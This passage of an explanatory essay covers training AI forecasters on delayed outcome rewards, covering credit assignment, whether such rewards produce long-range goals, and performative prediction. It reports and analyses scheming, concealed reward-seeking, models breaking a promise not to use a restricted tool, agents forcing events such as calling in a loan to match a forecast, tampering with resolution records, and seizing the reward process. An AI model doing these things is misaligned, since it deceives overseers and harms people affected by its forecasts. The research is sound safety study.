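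The figure of 340 assumes independent events, which is optimistic for long horizons. A jump in fuel prices, for example, could ground many airlines at once. If the outcomes have an average correlation of ρ and the forecaster errs in the same direction each time, n questions give only as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 340 questions are equivalent to 77 independent ones, and adding more questions from the same period can never raise that above 100. Delay makes this noise worse because a year contains 52 separate weeks, each with its own surprises, but barely more than one separate nine-month period.

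### One score for many steps

An AI forecaster that does its own research might search for Calder Air's accounts, read a rumour, run a calculation and settle on 70%. All these steps share one reward. A step that matters only slightly changes the average reward only a little, and noise in the outcomes can easily hide that change.

Scoring the model at several dates can give more detailed feedback. In *AlphaBet*, published in October 2026, Ye and colleagues have a model research the same event from scratch on successive dates, using only the news available by each date, and compare each forecast with the eventual outcome. Suppose the model put the chance that Calder Air would be flying in December at 70% in March, 50% in June and 90% in September. If the airline was flying then, the forecasts would have Brier scores of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.01, so the June research would get a lower reward than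 the September research.

This method turned 1,028 Polymarket events into 3,965 training tasks. Ye and colleagues trained the 106-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air on these tasks and compared it with the same model trained on one date per event. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so their scores are higher than those in the previous section.

| Version of GLM-4.5-Air | Brier score, *Forecast-Dojo* (230 events) | Correct top answer, *Forecast-Dojo* | Brier score, FutureX (343 questions) |
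|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 |
| Several dates, with a notebook | 0.630 | 49.3% | 0.545 |

The advantage of using several dates was greatest for early forecasts, at 0.072 for those made more than two weeks before the event ended and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. This is encouraging for long horizons, although "early" here means weeks, not months. But using several dates doesn't create new outcomes. The March, June and September forecasts about the same airline all share one outcome, so 3,965 tasks contain much less independent information than 3,965 events would. Part of the gain may come from practicing on more varied news.

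Ye and colleagues also tested which skills had improved. They gave the articles found by the trained and untrained versions to other models, which made forecasts without searching. Those models' Brier scores were 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained version's articles. When the trained and untrained versions read identical articles, the trained version's score was better by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities rather than finding it. This fits the credit problem, because the final probability affects the reward directly, while a search affects it only through the steps that follow.

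The last row of the table shows a similar effect. In that version, the model kept a notebook from one date to the next, which should have helped but made the results slightly worse. Ye and colleagues suspect that the cause is how rewards are assigned. A good note in March helps the forecast in June, but the reward for June doesn't go to the March answer. They leave sharing credit between dates to future work.

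### General methods for delayed rewards

Credit assignment is an old problem in reinforcement learning, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 core methods for language models alone. In this literature, "delay" usually means the number of steps between an action and its reward. A computer can play through thousands of steps of a video game quickly, but a forecast's outcome may take nine months to arrive, with the forecaster doing nothing in between. Methods that handle delays of many steps don't necessarily help with long waits.

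Reward redistribution moves the final reward back to the steps that earned it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains a second network on completed attempts to predict the final reward from the steps taken so far. Each step's reward is the change it makes in that prediction. If the predicted reward is −0.20 before the model reads Calder Air's accounts and −0.14 afterwards, reading them earns 0.06. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best strategy stays the same as long as the redistributed rewards add up to the original one. Learning is faster only if the network identifies the steps that matter. They tested the method on artificial tasks and Atari games, and among the Atari games it helped most in those with long delays. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a later variant that gives every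 step an equal share, which is close to what GRPO already does with a forecaster's answer.

In forecasting, the second network's task would be difficult. The expected Brier score depends on the true probability of the event, so a network that predicts the reward well must already be a good forecaster. The method would also penalize some useful discoveries. If a search reveals a hidden debt and the right forecast falls from 90% to 60%, the lowest achievable expected Brier penalty rises from 0.09 to 0.24, so the method penalizes the search by 0.15 even though it found important evidence. Evidence improves the expected score on average, so gains from other searches offset these penalties over many searches, but the penalties add more noise.

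Hindsight credit assignment starts from the result and asks how much more likely it makes each earlier action. In one version, from Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, an action a in situation x that ends with total reward z receives the credit

(1 − π(a | x) / h(a | x, z)) · z.

Here π is the usual probability of the action, and h is its probability among attempts that ended with z. Suppose the model checks an airline's accounts in 50% of all attempts, but in 60% of those that earned 0.9. Checking the accounts then gets a credit of (1 − 0.5/0.6) × 0.9 = 0.15. An action equally common in all attempts and in those that earned 0.9 gets no credit. The method needs an accurate estimate of h, which *GraphHCA* (2026) identifies as the main practical difficulty.

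Harutyunyan and colleagues showed on small illustrative tasks that hindsight can filter out noise the agent can't control. A forecaster can't control whether Calder Air survives either, but that noise is harder to remove because the outcome determines which forecast scores best. If the airline survives, the most optimistic forecast scores best, and hindsight credits whatever led to that forecast.

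*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates h by showing a language model the successful result and measuring the probability it then assigns to its earlier actions. This raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 66.1% to 73.8% in a simulated online shop and from 77.6% to 91.4% on household tasks described in text. In those tasks, unlike in forecasting, the agent's own actions bring about the success. A model shown that Calder Air survived would probably assign a higher probability to every optimistic step, including the reliance on a single press report, so training would again reward luck.

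None of these three studies tested its method on forecasting. Both approaches learn from completed attempts, so they can divide up the reward for the airline forecast but can't supply it before 1 December. An earlier signal requires a different target, such as a later forecast (as in temporal-difference learning) or a grader's marks for individual steps.

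## Whether delayed rewards give a model long-horizon goals

Delay and noise make outcome rewards inefficient. The fear that these rewards are also unsafe, because they could give a model goals about distant events, rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Judging long-range forecasts by results means rewarding consequences that lie months away.
2. Training favors models that pursue whatever earns the reward.
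3. A model that pursues such rewards comes to care about distant outcomes.
4. That care carries over to other tasks and gives the model reasons to seek influence.

The argument fails if any one of these is false.

### Four meanings of "horizon"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for four things. The reward delay is the calendar time between an answer and its reward. The episode length is the duration of the activity that trainers treat as one unit, such as a single forecast or a game of chess. The optimization horizon is how far into the future an action's consequences count when training reinforces that action. The goal horizon is how far into the future the trained model's own goals extend.

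| Training on Calder Air | Reward delay | Episode length | Optimization horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed question | Seconds | Minutes | Minutes |
| Live question, with the answer stored until December | Nine months | Minutes | Up to nine months, if the forecast can change anything |
| Agent that manages a loan to the airline until December, for one final reward | Up to nine months | Nine months | Nine months |
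| Grader who marks the rationale on 1 March | Minutes | Minutes | Minutes |

The table has no column for goal horizon because the training setup doesn't determine it. Any of the setups listed could in principle produce a model with goals that extend anywhere from five minutes to a century ahead.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar distinction in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith uses "intuitive episode" for whatever unit the trainers decide to reward, and "incentivized episode" for the period whose consequences can affect the updates. The incentivized episode is therefore the same as the optimization horizon. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period can't exceed six months, because no update can respond to anything that happens after training ends.

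A "long-horizon task" is different from a long-horizon goal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run with 98 actions in 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside the system, when the agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Researchers also measure tasks by how long they would take a person. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim et al., 2026) reports that models trained on shortened tasks cope better with longer versions. This finding is about ability, and a model that can do a week's work does not necessarily have goals about what happens the following week.

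### The same update in a second or in nine months

The reward for a live forecast depends on later events, which makes the first premise look obviously true, but those events may not be consequences of the forecast. Nobody can score the Calder Air forecast the model wrote in March before 1 December, so its reward depends on whether the airline has survived nine months later. The airline's survival depends on its cash, its lenders and its summer bookings, so it is a consequence of the forecast only if the forecast affects one of them.

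The policy-gradient formula, in the standard form that *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives, makes this precise. Let o be the outcome, f(y) the probability stated in answer y, and r(f(y), o) the reward. The average update direction for question x is

g = Σ_y πθ(y | x) Σ_o P(o | x, y) · r(f(y), o) · ∇θ log πθ(y | x).

P(o | x, y) is the chance of outcome o given x if the model gives answer y. If the forecast can't affect the event, this chance is the same for every answer and can be written as P(o | x). The formula does not include the reward delay.

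Suppose the model samples forecasts of 0.7 and 0.6, and the airline is flying in December. The negative Brier scores are −0.09 and −0.16, and their average is −0.125, so the update multiplies the direction for the first answer by +0.035 and the direction for the second by −0.035. These numbers are the same whether a program calculates them one second after the answers, on a replayed question, or nine months later, on a live one.

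This assumes that the trainer updates the same version of the model that wrote the answers. It also assumes that the trainer doesn't discount late rewards, but a discount would make the update smaller without changing its direction, as if the trainer had lowered the learning rate. At 10% a month, both numbers would be multiplied by 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

Delay alone therefore adds no pressure towards long-range goals. Replay also wouldn't prevent a model from learning such goals. If nine-month questions somehow taught a model to care about the distant future, replaying them would teach it equally well, because the prompts and updates are identical. Replay does rule out rewarding a model for influencing an event, because no answer can change an outcome already recorded.

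The premise would be true in two cases. In the first, the forecast affects the event, for instance by frightening the airline's lenders. P(o | x, y) would then depend on the answer, and training would reinforce accuracy and also any influence on the event that raises the reward.

The other is a model that acts repeatedly before the question resolves. Take the agent that manages a loan to Calder Air and receives a single reward R in December. The update for the whole episode is proportional to

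R · Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | hₜ),

where aₜ is the action at step t and hₜ is everything the agent has seen by then. A call to another creditor in March becomes more likely if it raises R in December, so training now really does reward consequences nine months away. The forecasting studies avoid this, because even *AlphaBet*, with its several forecasts per event, rewards each one separately.

### Models that care about the score

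A third route is that the model might learn that it will receive a score and come to value that score, even if its forecast has no effect. This requires the second premise, that training produces models that pursue reward, and the evidence for that premise has become stronger.

The most direct test is *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research. It used several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a compact style of Python code while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The difference between the two copies'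 coding styles shows how far the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

This difference tended to grow over the course of reinforcement learning. When the conflict was between two authorities other than the grader, the differences stayed small. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, explains that the researchers trained the beliefs into the model because a model may recognize a claim in its prompt as part of a test. As a check, they applied the method to a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards. It scored 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The score of a similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less.

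Still, reinforcement only makes rewarded behavior more likely, and a model can earn rewards without aiming at them. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent whose coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for coins. A forecasting model could likewise learn to check base rates and distrust single press reports without considering its score. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. The premise is plausible for models that have had extensive reinforcement learning, but the researchers didn't test a model trained only to forecast.

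If a forecaster does value its score, when it gets the score can matter. The Calder Air question resolves on 1 December whatever happens, so an impatient forecaster discounts both possible scores equally and still does best by stating its true probability. But some questions can resolve early. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) prove in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that an impatient forecaster then has an incentive to overstate the chance of an event that can happen early but can't be ruled out early.

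Suppose the question is whether Calder Air will file for insolvency within two years. The true probability is p = 0.5, including a chance of p₁ = 0.2 that it files in the first year. To keep the example simple, the score arrives after one year if the airline has filed by then and after two years otherwise. If the forecaster values the earlier score 50% more (r = 0.5), the best forecast under the Brier score is

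G = (p + p₁r) / (1 + p₁r) = 0.6 / 1.1 ≈ 0.545.

With no impatience, r is 0 and the best forecast is 0.5 again.

Hoga and Lehmann found the predicted pattern among 202 human forecasters on Metaculus. Events they gave a 25% probability happened 23.2% of the time if the question had a fixed date, but only 17.1% of the time if the event could happen on any day. The pattern held after they adjusted for topic and differences between forecasters. People may also overestimate sudden events for reasons unrelated to impatience, so the cause is less certain than the pattern. Impatience, the proposed cause, means caring too much about the near future, which is the opposite of the safety worry about long-horizon goals.

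### Goals that outlast the episode

The third premise is that a model trained this way develops goals about distant outcomes. Carlsmith's case for it is that goals don't normally come with time limits, which has little to do with delayed rewards. A model that gets five minutes for each mathematics problem could learn the goal "solve the problem I've been given", and that goal doesn't expire after five minutes. A forecaster could similarly learn the goal of being right about Calder Air, and that goal would depend on what happened in December even if the reward arrived in March.

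*Non-myopia stories*, a collection of other arguments for this, suggests that training may favor broad goals because they are simpler. For example, "be obedient" covers many cases that would otherwise need separate rules. Models may also measure time in words or steps, in which case a time limit they learn in training wouldn't correspond to any particular number of days. And a model with a mix of short-term impulses might reflect on them and conclude that it wants something long-term, as some people do.

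All of this would also apply to a model that a grader rewards within minutes. If goals have no time limit by default, rewarding a model for its reasoning does not add one.

The main reason to doubt the premise, which Carlsmith also gives, is that training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything beyond the optimization horizon, and penalizes it for doing so when that reduces its reward. If the mathematics model spends its five minutes on a letter urging people to solve the problem in the next century, it scores worse than a model that does the mathematics. Trainers can also create such temptations on purpose, for example by offering a model some gold coins now or more later, and penalizing it for waiting. This works less well once a model understands that it is in training, because it might take the coins now just to protect its long-term goal from being trained away.

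Few temptations of this kind arise naturally in forecasting. A model that has a hidden goal about whether Calder Air survives can still give an honest forecast of 70% and lose nothing. Training on forecasts alone would therefore do little to remove a long-range goal that arose for some other reason.

A commenter on Carlsmith's discussion of episodes objects to the idea of "direct" pressure, arguing that trainers could reward a model today for whatever behavior best indicates that it cares about the next century. The reward would arrive within the episode but still favor a goal that extends far beyond it. On this view, what matters is how strongly high rewards correlate with long-range goals. Carlsmith partly concedes the point. He says a model with a long-range goal could sometimes earn more reward than one with a short-range goal, perhaps because the long-range goal is simpler and leaves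 more capacity for the task.

In another of Carlsmith's scenarios, training itself extends the time horizon of a model's goal. A model that earns mediocre rewards with a short-term goal might earn more if it had a long-term goal and performed well in training in order to achieve it. But training changes a model in small steps and favors only steps that improve the reward. Extending the goal's horizon slightly probably wouldn't produce this strategy, so there may be no series of small improvements that leads to it. Carlsmith considers the scenario doubtful but does not rule it out.

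The training algorithm can also affect whether an agent acts for later rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) tested simple agents on a game in which each day's choice affects the next day's reward. In Carlsmith's version, an agent can take 1 point today or give 10 points to tomorrow's agent. Each day is a separate episode, so a short-sighted agent should always take the point. Agents trained with basic policy gradients did so. Some agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it, gave up their own reward almost 90% of the time. An agent that usually gives points tends to have received them from the day before, so giving becomes associated with high rewards.

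GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the forecasting studies, should avoid this problem because it compares answers to the same prompt. After a gift, taking earns 11 points and giving earns 10. Without a gift, taking earns 1 point and giving earns 0. Taking earns one more point than giving in both cases. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes trying the game on language models, which would test this reasoning.

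Rohin Shah, who heads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, does not expect the third premise to hold by default. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers might run reinforcement learning over a week or a month at most. The natural prediction is then that the model will take every opportunity to score highly within that period. Shah accepts that short-range deception could generalize to long-range goals and knows of no argument that rules it out.

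Even models that want reward could differ in how far ahead their goals extend. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that wanting a high reward in the current episode is only one of several similar motivations that training could produce. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) gives rough odds for near-future reward-seeking models: 55% that they want reward only in the current episode, 25% that they want it across episodes and hide this to avoid correction, and 20% that they want it across episodes without hiding it.

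These odds are one writer's judgment, and the reasons for them don't involve reward delay. One is that models learn from text that often treats all copies of a model as a single individual, so a model might want rewards for every copy. Another is that training penalizes this motive when episodes interact. For example, some trainers reward a model for honestly reporting what it did in an earlier episode, so a model that covered up for that episode would lose reward. Replayed forecasting questions are isolated from one another, so training on them would do little to discourage the motive.

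### Training on long episodes

Developers may also deliberately train models to pursue long-term results. Carlsmith considers a model trained on month-long episodes, where each update depends on what the model's actions caused during the month. Such training still doesn't push the model to care about the year five trillion, and it penalizes the model for giving up reward within the month for gains after it. But Carlsmith thinks it makes goals with no time limit somewhat more likely. The model would practice reasoning about long-run consequences and get better at predicting them, and those habits could serve a long-range goal.

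Carlsmith also suspects that a model used to caring about a year would drop the time limit more readily than one used to caring about five minutes, but admits to having no good justification for this. Simplicity doesn't provide one, because "five minutes" isn't obviously a simpler limit than "a month".

The part about habits might apply to a forecaster whose answers have no effect, but the part about acting over a month does not. Forecasting events nine months ahead gives a model plenty of practice in thinking about the long run. It also gets this practice from replayed questions and from a grader who asks for careful reasoning about events that far ahead.

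Year-long episodes are impractical because a developer can't complete enough of them, which is also the problem with nine-month waits. A company that wants an AI to maximize next year's profit would more likely reward each action immediately, based on an assessor's estimate of its long-term effect. MONA, a method for keeping training short-sighted, also relies on this kind of estimate. Rewarding actions this way keeps the optimization horizon short, but the assessor is trying to reward concern for the long term. Carlsmith expects the model either to learn to please the assessor or to acquire the long-range goal the company wanted.

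A model may still develop long-term goals when its reasoning is graded immediately, which weakens the safety case for reasoning rewards. Immediate grading may also be worse at distinguishing the intended long-term goal from a dangerous one. An assessor might see that a plan will probably make a company successful in three years but miss the harm it will do to others, whereas a reward based on what actually happened could take that harm into account.

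### From distant goals to influence

The fourth premise claims both that the concern spreads to other tasks and that it makes influence attractive. There is some evidence that what a model learns in training can spread. Højmark and colleagues also gave their models a task that required a restricted tool, and made them promise a supervisor not to use it. Some copies had learned that graders reward finishing the task at any cost, and others that graders reward honesty. This difference affected whether the models kept their promise much more in the late version than in the early one. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, gave a similar result. Training focused on capabilities had changed how the model behaved in tests of honesty.

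Attention to the grader spread in that experiment, but it doesn't follow that a concern for airlines in December would spread to coding or customer service.

The claim about influence is stronger in theory. Money, access and freedom from correction are useful for almost any long-term goal. *Scheming AIs* argues that a very wide range of goals could give a model reason to perform well in training if that is a good way to gain power. A model that wanted its 70% forecast to look good could benefit from influence over whether Calder Air's lenders extend their loans.

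Influence is useful to a model only if it pays off within the model's goal horizon. According to Shah, taking over the world would be a sensible step only for a model whose goals reach well beyond a week or a month. A nine-month horizon falls somewhere between a month and the horizon Shah has in mind. Carlsmith notes that even a model with a one-month horizon would have reason to help seize control of its reward process if this paid off within the month. A longer horizon allows more such schemes, so the danger should grow gradually as the horizon lengthens.

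People could still use a model with short-term goals for long-term projects. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year and asks an AI for one step at a time. The AI cares only about immediate approval. If the person can recognize good steps they couldn't have invented, the AI can still do superhuman long-range planning. Carlsmith considers this considerably safer than an AI that itself wants the billion dollars.

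However, Carlsmith shares the worry that such a system can be turned into a dangerous long-term optimizer "fairly easily". Models trained only to predict the next word already contain a lot of knowledge about how companies fail and how elections unfold over years. Further training would only have to direct that knowledge towards a goal, and a simple program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step might be enough. If so, avoiding outcome rewards offers limited protection, because a model that learned long-range forecasting from a grader's marks would be just as easy to redirect. But Carlsmith points out that many powerful things become dangerous with the wrong instructions, and this doesn't make them as risky as an AI that already has a dangerous goal.

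### Measurements of time preference

Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how language models weigh the present against the future. Most offered a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. A common model of human choices sets the present value of an amount A after a delay of D days at

V = A / (1 + kD),

where a larger k means more impatience. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found values of k below 0.005 for language models, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in nine months is worth about $22 today to a typical person and at least $42 to a model.

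The same study gives reasons not to call this apparent patience a goal. Asking the models to reason step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. The researchers also offered models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the first option could meet. About half the time, Qwen3-4B chose the option that would arrive too late, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Of 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time, and some of the smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

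Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed Qwen3-4B's time preference by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which multiplied the odds of a long-term choice by about 3.4. This fits the view that a model's time preference is easy to redirect, although they tested only one small model on forced choices between two options.

Other results conflict. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o's choices closely follow a human-like discount curve and that this curve fits larger models better. It concludes that these models place considerable weight on the future, but its main analysis leaves out models without a consistent curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no regular discounting in most of the models it tested, using sums of about $25 to $85. In *EconEvals* (2025), the model chooses on behalf of a user, so its answers may reflect what it considers good financial advice. Hypothetical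 money questions in general have this problem, because a model can recommend patience without wanting anything itself.

The claim that delayed rewards create long-range goals has no direct test, because none of these experiments compared the goal horizons of copies of the same model trained with different reward delays or episode lengths. One could train copies of a model on identical forecasting questions, rewarding some immediately and others a month later, and train further copies as agents whose episodes last an hour or a month. All the copies would then face unrelated tasks in which they could give up reward now for influence later. The update formula predicts no difference between the forecasters as long as their answers can't affect the events, but it makes no such prediction for the agents.

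## When a forecast can change the event

A proper scoring rule is guaranteed to reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. That is a safe assumption for football matches and the temperature in Dallas, but a less safe one for Calder Air, whose lenders might read a respected model's forecast before deciding whether to extend its loan. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call forecasts that influence their own outcomes performative. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

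### The worst score for the only accurate forecast

Suppose the lenders' reactions are such that, when the model states a probability p, the true probability of Calder Air flying on 1 December becomes

q = 0.2 + 0.6p.

Only one forecast is accurate here, because p = q only at 0.5. The expected Brier score is

E = (p − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.25 − 0.2(p − 0.5)².

| Stated probability p | True probability q | Penalty for error, (p − q)² | Unpredictability of the event, q(1 − q) | Expected Brier score |
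|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.006 | 0.236 | 0.242 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.026 | 0.192 | 0.218 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The accurate forecast has the worst expected score. A forecast of 1 is wrong by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the expected penalty, but it also makes the event easier to predict, which reduces the penalty by 0.09. A forecast of 0 scores just as well, so the reward does not favor a rescued airline over a bankrupt one.

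This is one case of the setup in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), where q changes by α for every unit change in p. If the accurate answer is 0.5, the expected score is 0.25 + (1 − 2α)(p − 0.5)², so honesty is best as long as α is below 0.5. If the accurate answer is not 0.5, even weak influence distorts the forecast. With q = 0.56 + 0.2p, for example, the accurate answer is 0.7, but the best-scoring forecast is about 0.77, which produces a true probability of 0.71.

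### What proper scoring rules still guarantee

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. For any such rule, there are situations where only one forecast is accurate but another scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate.

Under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the probability that results from it is at most α times the forecast's distance from 0.5. A forecaster with little influence on the event therefore has little reason to misstate the probability. In 948 simulated situations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it produced, measured as straight-line distance.

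For yes/no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but the penalty for the same mistake is then exponentially larger at some probabilities than at others. A model trained on such a rule might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but only within a specific model of yes/no forecasts and audits.

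Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals for training. A performatively optimal model has the lowest expected loss when its own influence counts, which in the airline example means a forecast of 0 or 1. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that result from its own use, which means a forecast of 0.5. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the influence is weak enough. If a model starts at 0.9 and the trainer keeps correcting it to the frequency observed in many similar cases, its next forecasts are 0.74, 0.64 and 0.59, and they approach 0.5.

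*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods of this kind end at the point with the highest expected loss, as they do here. That is a failure if the goal is a low loss, but 0.5 is the only useful answer for a lender who wants to know the airline's chances.

When a forecast affects the event, several different forecasts can be accurate, so accuracy alone may not determine which one a model should give. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers who use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Given the reactions they assume, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so it doesn't distinguish a forecast that makes a run unlikely from one that makes it likely. Retraining would lead to a forecast of 90% if the model started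 above 60%, and 10% if it started below.

*Recursive forecasting*, a post by Arun on Redwood Research's blog, gives an example with higher stakes. Several AI labs ask a forecasting system whether their rivals will stick to cautious release schedules for the next six months. It predicts that competition will make most of them speed up. Each lab concludes that it would only lose influence by slowing down alone, so it speeds up too. The forecast turns out to be accurate, mainly because the labs read it.

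A good track record would not reveal that a forecaster was influencing the events it predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

### Whether training would find the distortion

An incentive to distort forecasts matters only if training responds to it. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that the result depends on whether the algorithm treats each outcome as fixed. If it does, and moves the forecast towards whatever would have scored better against that outcome, training tends to lead to accurate forecasts. Policy gradients reinforce forecasts that scored well, including those that did so by influencing the outcome, so they tend to lead to the distorted optimum.

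Most of the forecasting studies used policy gradients, but many also compared several answers to the same question, which changes the result. Suppose a model gives one published forecast per question, sometimes 0.7 and sometimes 0.9. In the airline example, the expected scores are 0.242 and 0.218, so training favors 0.9. Suppose instead that the model samples both answers to the same question, as in GRPO, and the trainer publishes only the 0.9. Both answers are then scored against the same event, which has a true probability of 0.74, and their expected scores are 0.194 for 0.7 and 0.218 for 0.9. Training favors 0.7, and it would also favor 0.7 if the trainer had published that answer. Making the event more predictable improves both scores equally, so the benefit disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's average.

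When a forecast has only a weak influence on the event, a model will also find it hard to learn by trial and error to exploit that influence. In the example with α = 0.2, the distorted forecast improves the expected score by less than 0.003. If the honest and distorted forecasts were scored on separate questions, each would need about 50,000 questions for that gain to equal two standard errors. Noise in the outcomes makes this kind of manipulation hard to learn, just as it makes honest forecasting hard to learn.

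A model that reasons about its own score would need fewer trials. It could search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the highest expected score, which *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists as one way influence-seeking could arise. People might also keep whichever models have the best record on published forecasts, which would favor influential models even if the training algorithm didn't. And a model trained only on historical data might start using its influence once it has information that people act on its answers, so training on replayed questions doesn't guarantee how it will behave afterward.

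No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to show a trained forecasting model exploiting its influence in this way. The closest is Hudson's 2024 experiment, which used a toy problem. A simulated decision-maker used a model's predictions to choose among eight actions, and the training gradient included the effect of those predictions on the choice. The model's predictions became more accurate for the chosen actions but less accurate on average across all actions, because the model steered the decision-maker towards predictable ones. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early. The experiment shows that a model can learn manipulation when the gradient points directly towards it, but not that a language model would learn it from scores alone.

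### Three routes to a better score

A published forecast can raise the forecaster's score by changing what people do. An agent can also act to bring about the predicted event, or tamper with the record used to resolve the question.

| Training setup | Forecast moves people | Model brings the event about | Model tampers with the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed question | No | No | No |
| Live question, forecast kept secret until resolution | No | No | No |
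| Live question, forecast published | Yes | Only through its readers | Only through its readers |
| Agent that forecasts and also acts | Yes, if people see the forecast | Yes | Yes, if it can reach the record |

The table covers only the event used for training. The two rows without influence also assume that the model can act only through its answer. A live forecaster with unrestricted web access belongs in the last row if it can post messages or edit pages.

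An agent that can act can influence an outcome more directly than by persuasion. If the agent that manages the loan to Calder Air is also rewarded for forecasting whether the airline survives, it could state a 0.05 probability of survival and then call in the loan. An accuracy reward doesn't depend on which outcome the agent brings about, so the agent would favor the easiest one, and making an airline fail is easier than saving it. Arun suggests using the AI only for forecasts while a question is open, but notes that this would severely limit its usefulness if questions stay open for long.

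An agent can tamper with the record of an event without changing the event itself. If a question about whether an airline will be flying resolves from a flight-tracking page that the agent can edit, the agent can forecast a probability of 1, mark the airline as flying, and get a perfect score while every plane is on the ground. The scoring rule still works as designed, but it now rewards forecasts of what the page will show. Automated resolution, as in *FutureWorld* and *Future-as-Label*, may make tampering easier, because a planted article could be enough to cause a wrong resolution.

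Arun distinguishes this kind of measurement tampering from reward signal capture, in which AI systems take control of how rewards are calculated and given. A model asked to forecast an AI takeover might predict that the AI systems in charge afterwards would decide its reward, and so might give whatever answer they would reward. The risk is lower for questions that resolve well before such a takeover could happen.

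### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

One remedy is to reward only forecasts that had no readers. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual oracle, an oracle being an AI that only answers questions. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, which they call erasure events, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, people read the answer but the AI gets no reward. The reward is therefore

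R = I · S(F, o),

where I is 1 if an erasure takes place and 0 otherwise, o is the answer, F is the quantity it predicts and S is a proper scoring rule. The best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. Persuading readers earns nothing, because every answer with readers has a reward of zero.

The main drawback is that people read a prediction of what would happen if nobody saw it. Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the company made its normal profit. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of normal plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. For the company with a normal profit of 25, the correct unread prediction is 25, but publishing it raises the actual profit to 32.5.

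Rewards also become scarce. If the system hides 1% of its answers and scores only those, it needs about 34,000 live forecasts to get 340 scored outcomes, the number needed earlier to separate two similar forecasters. Users must also do without the hidden answers. They can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The design also relies on an automatic scorer that the AI can't manipulate, so it doesn't prevent tampering with the record.

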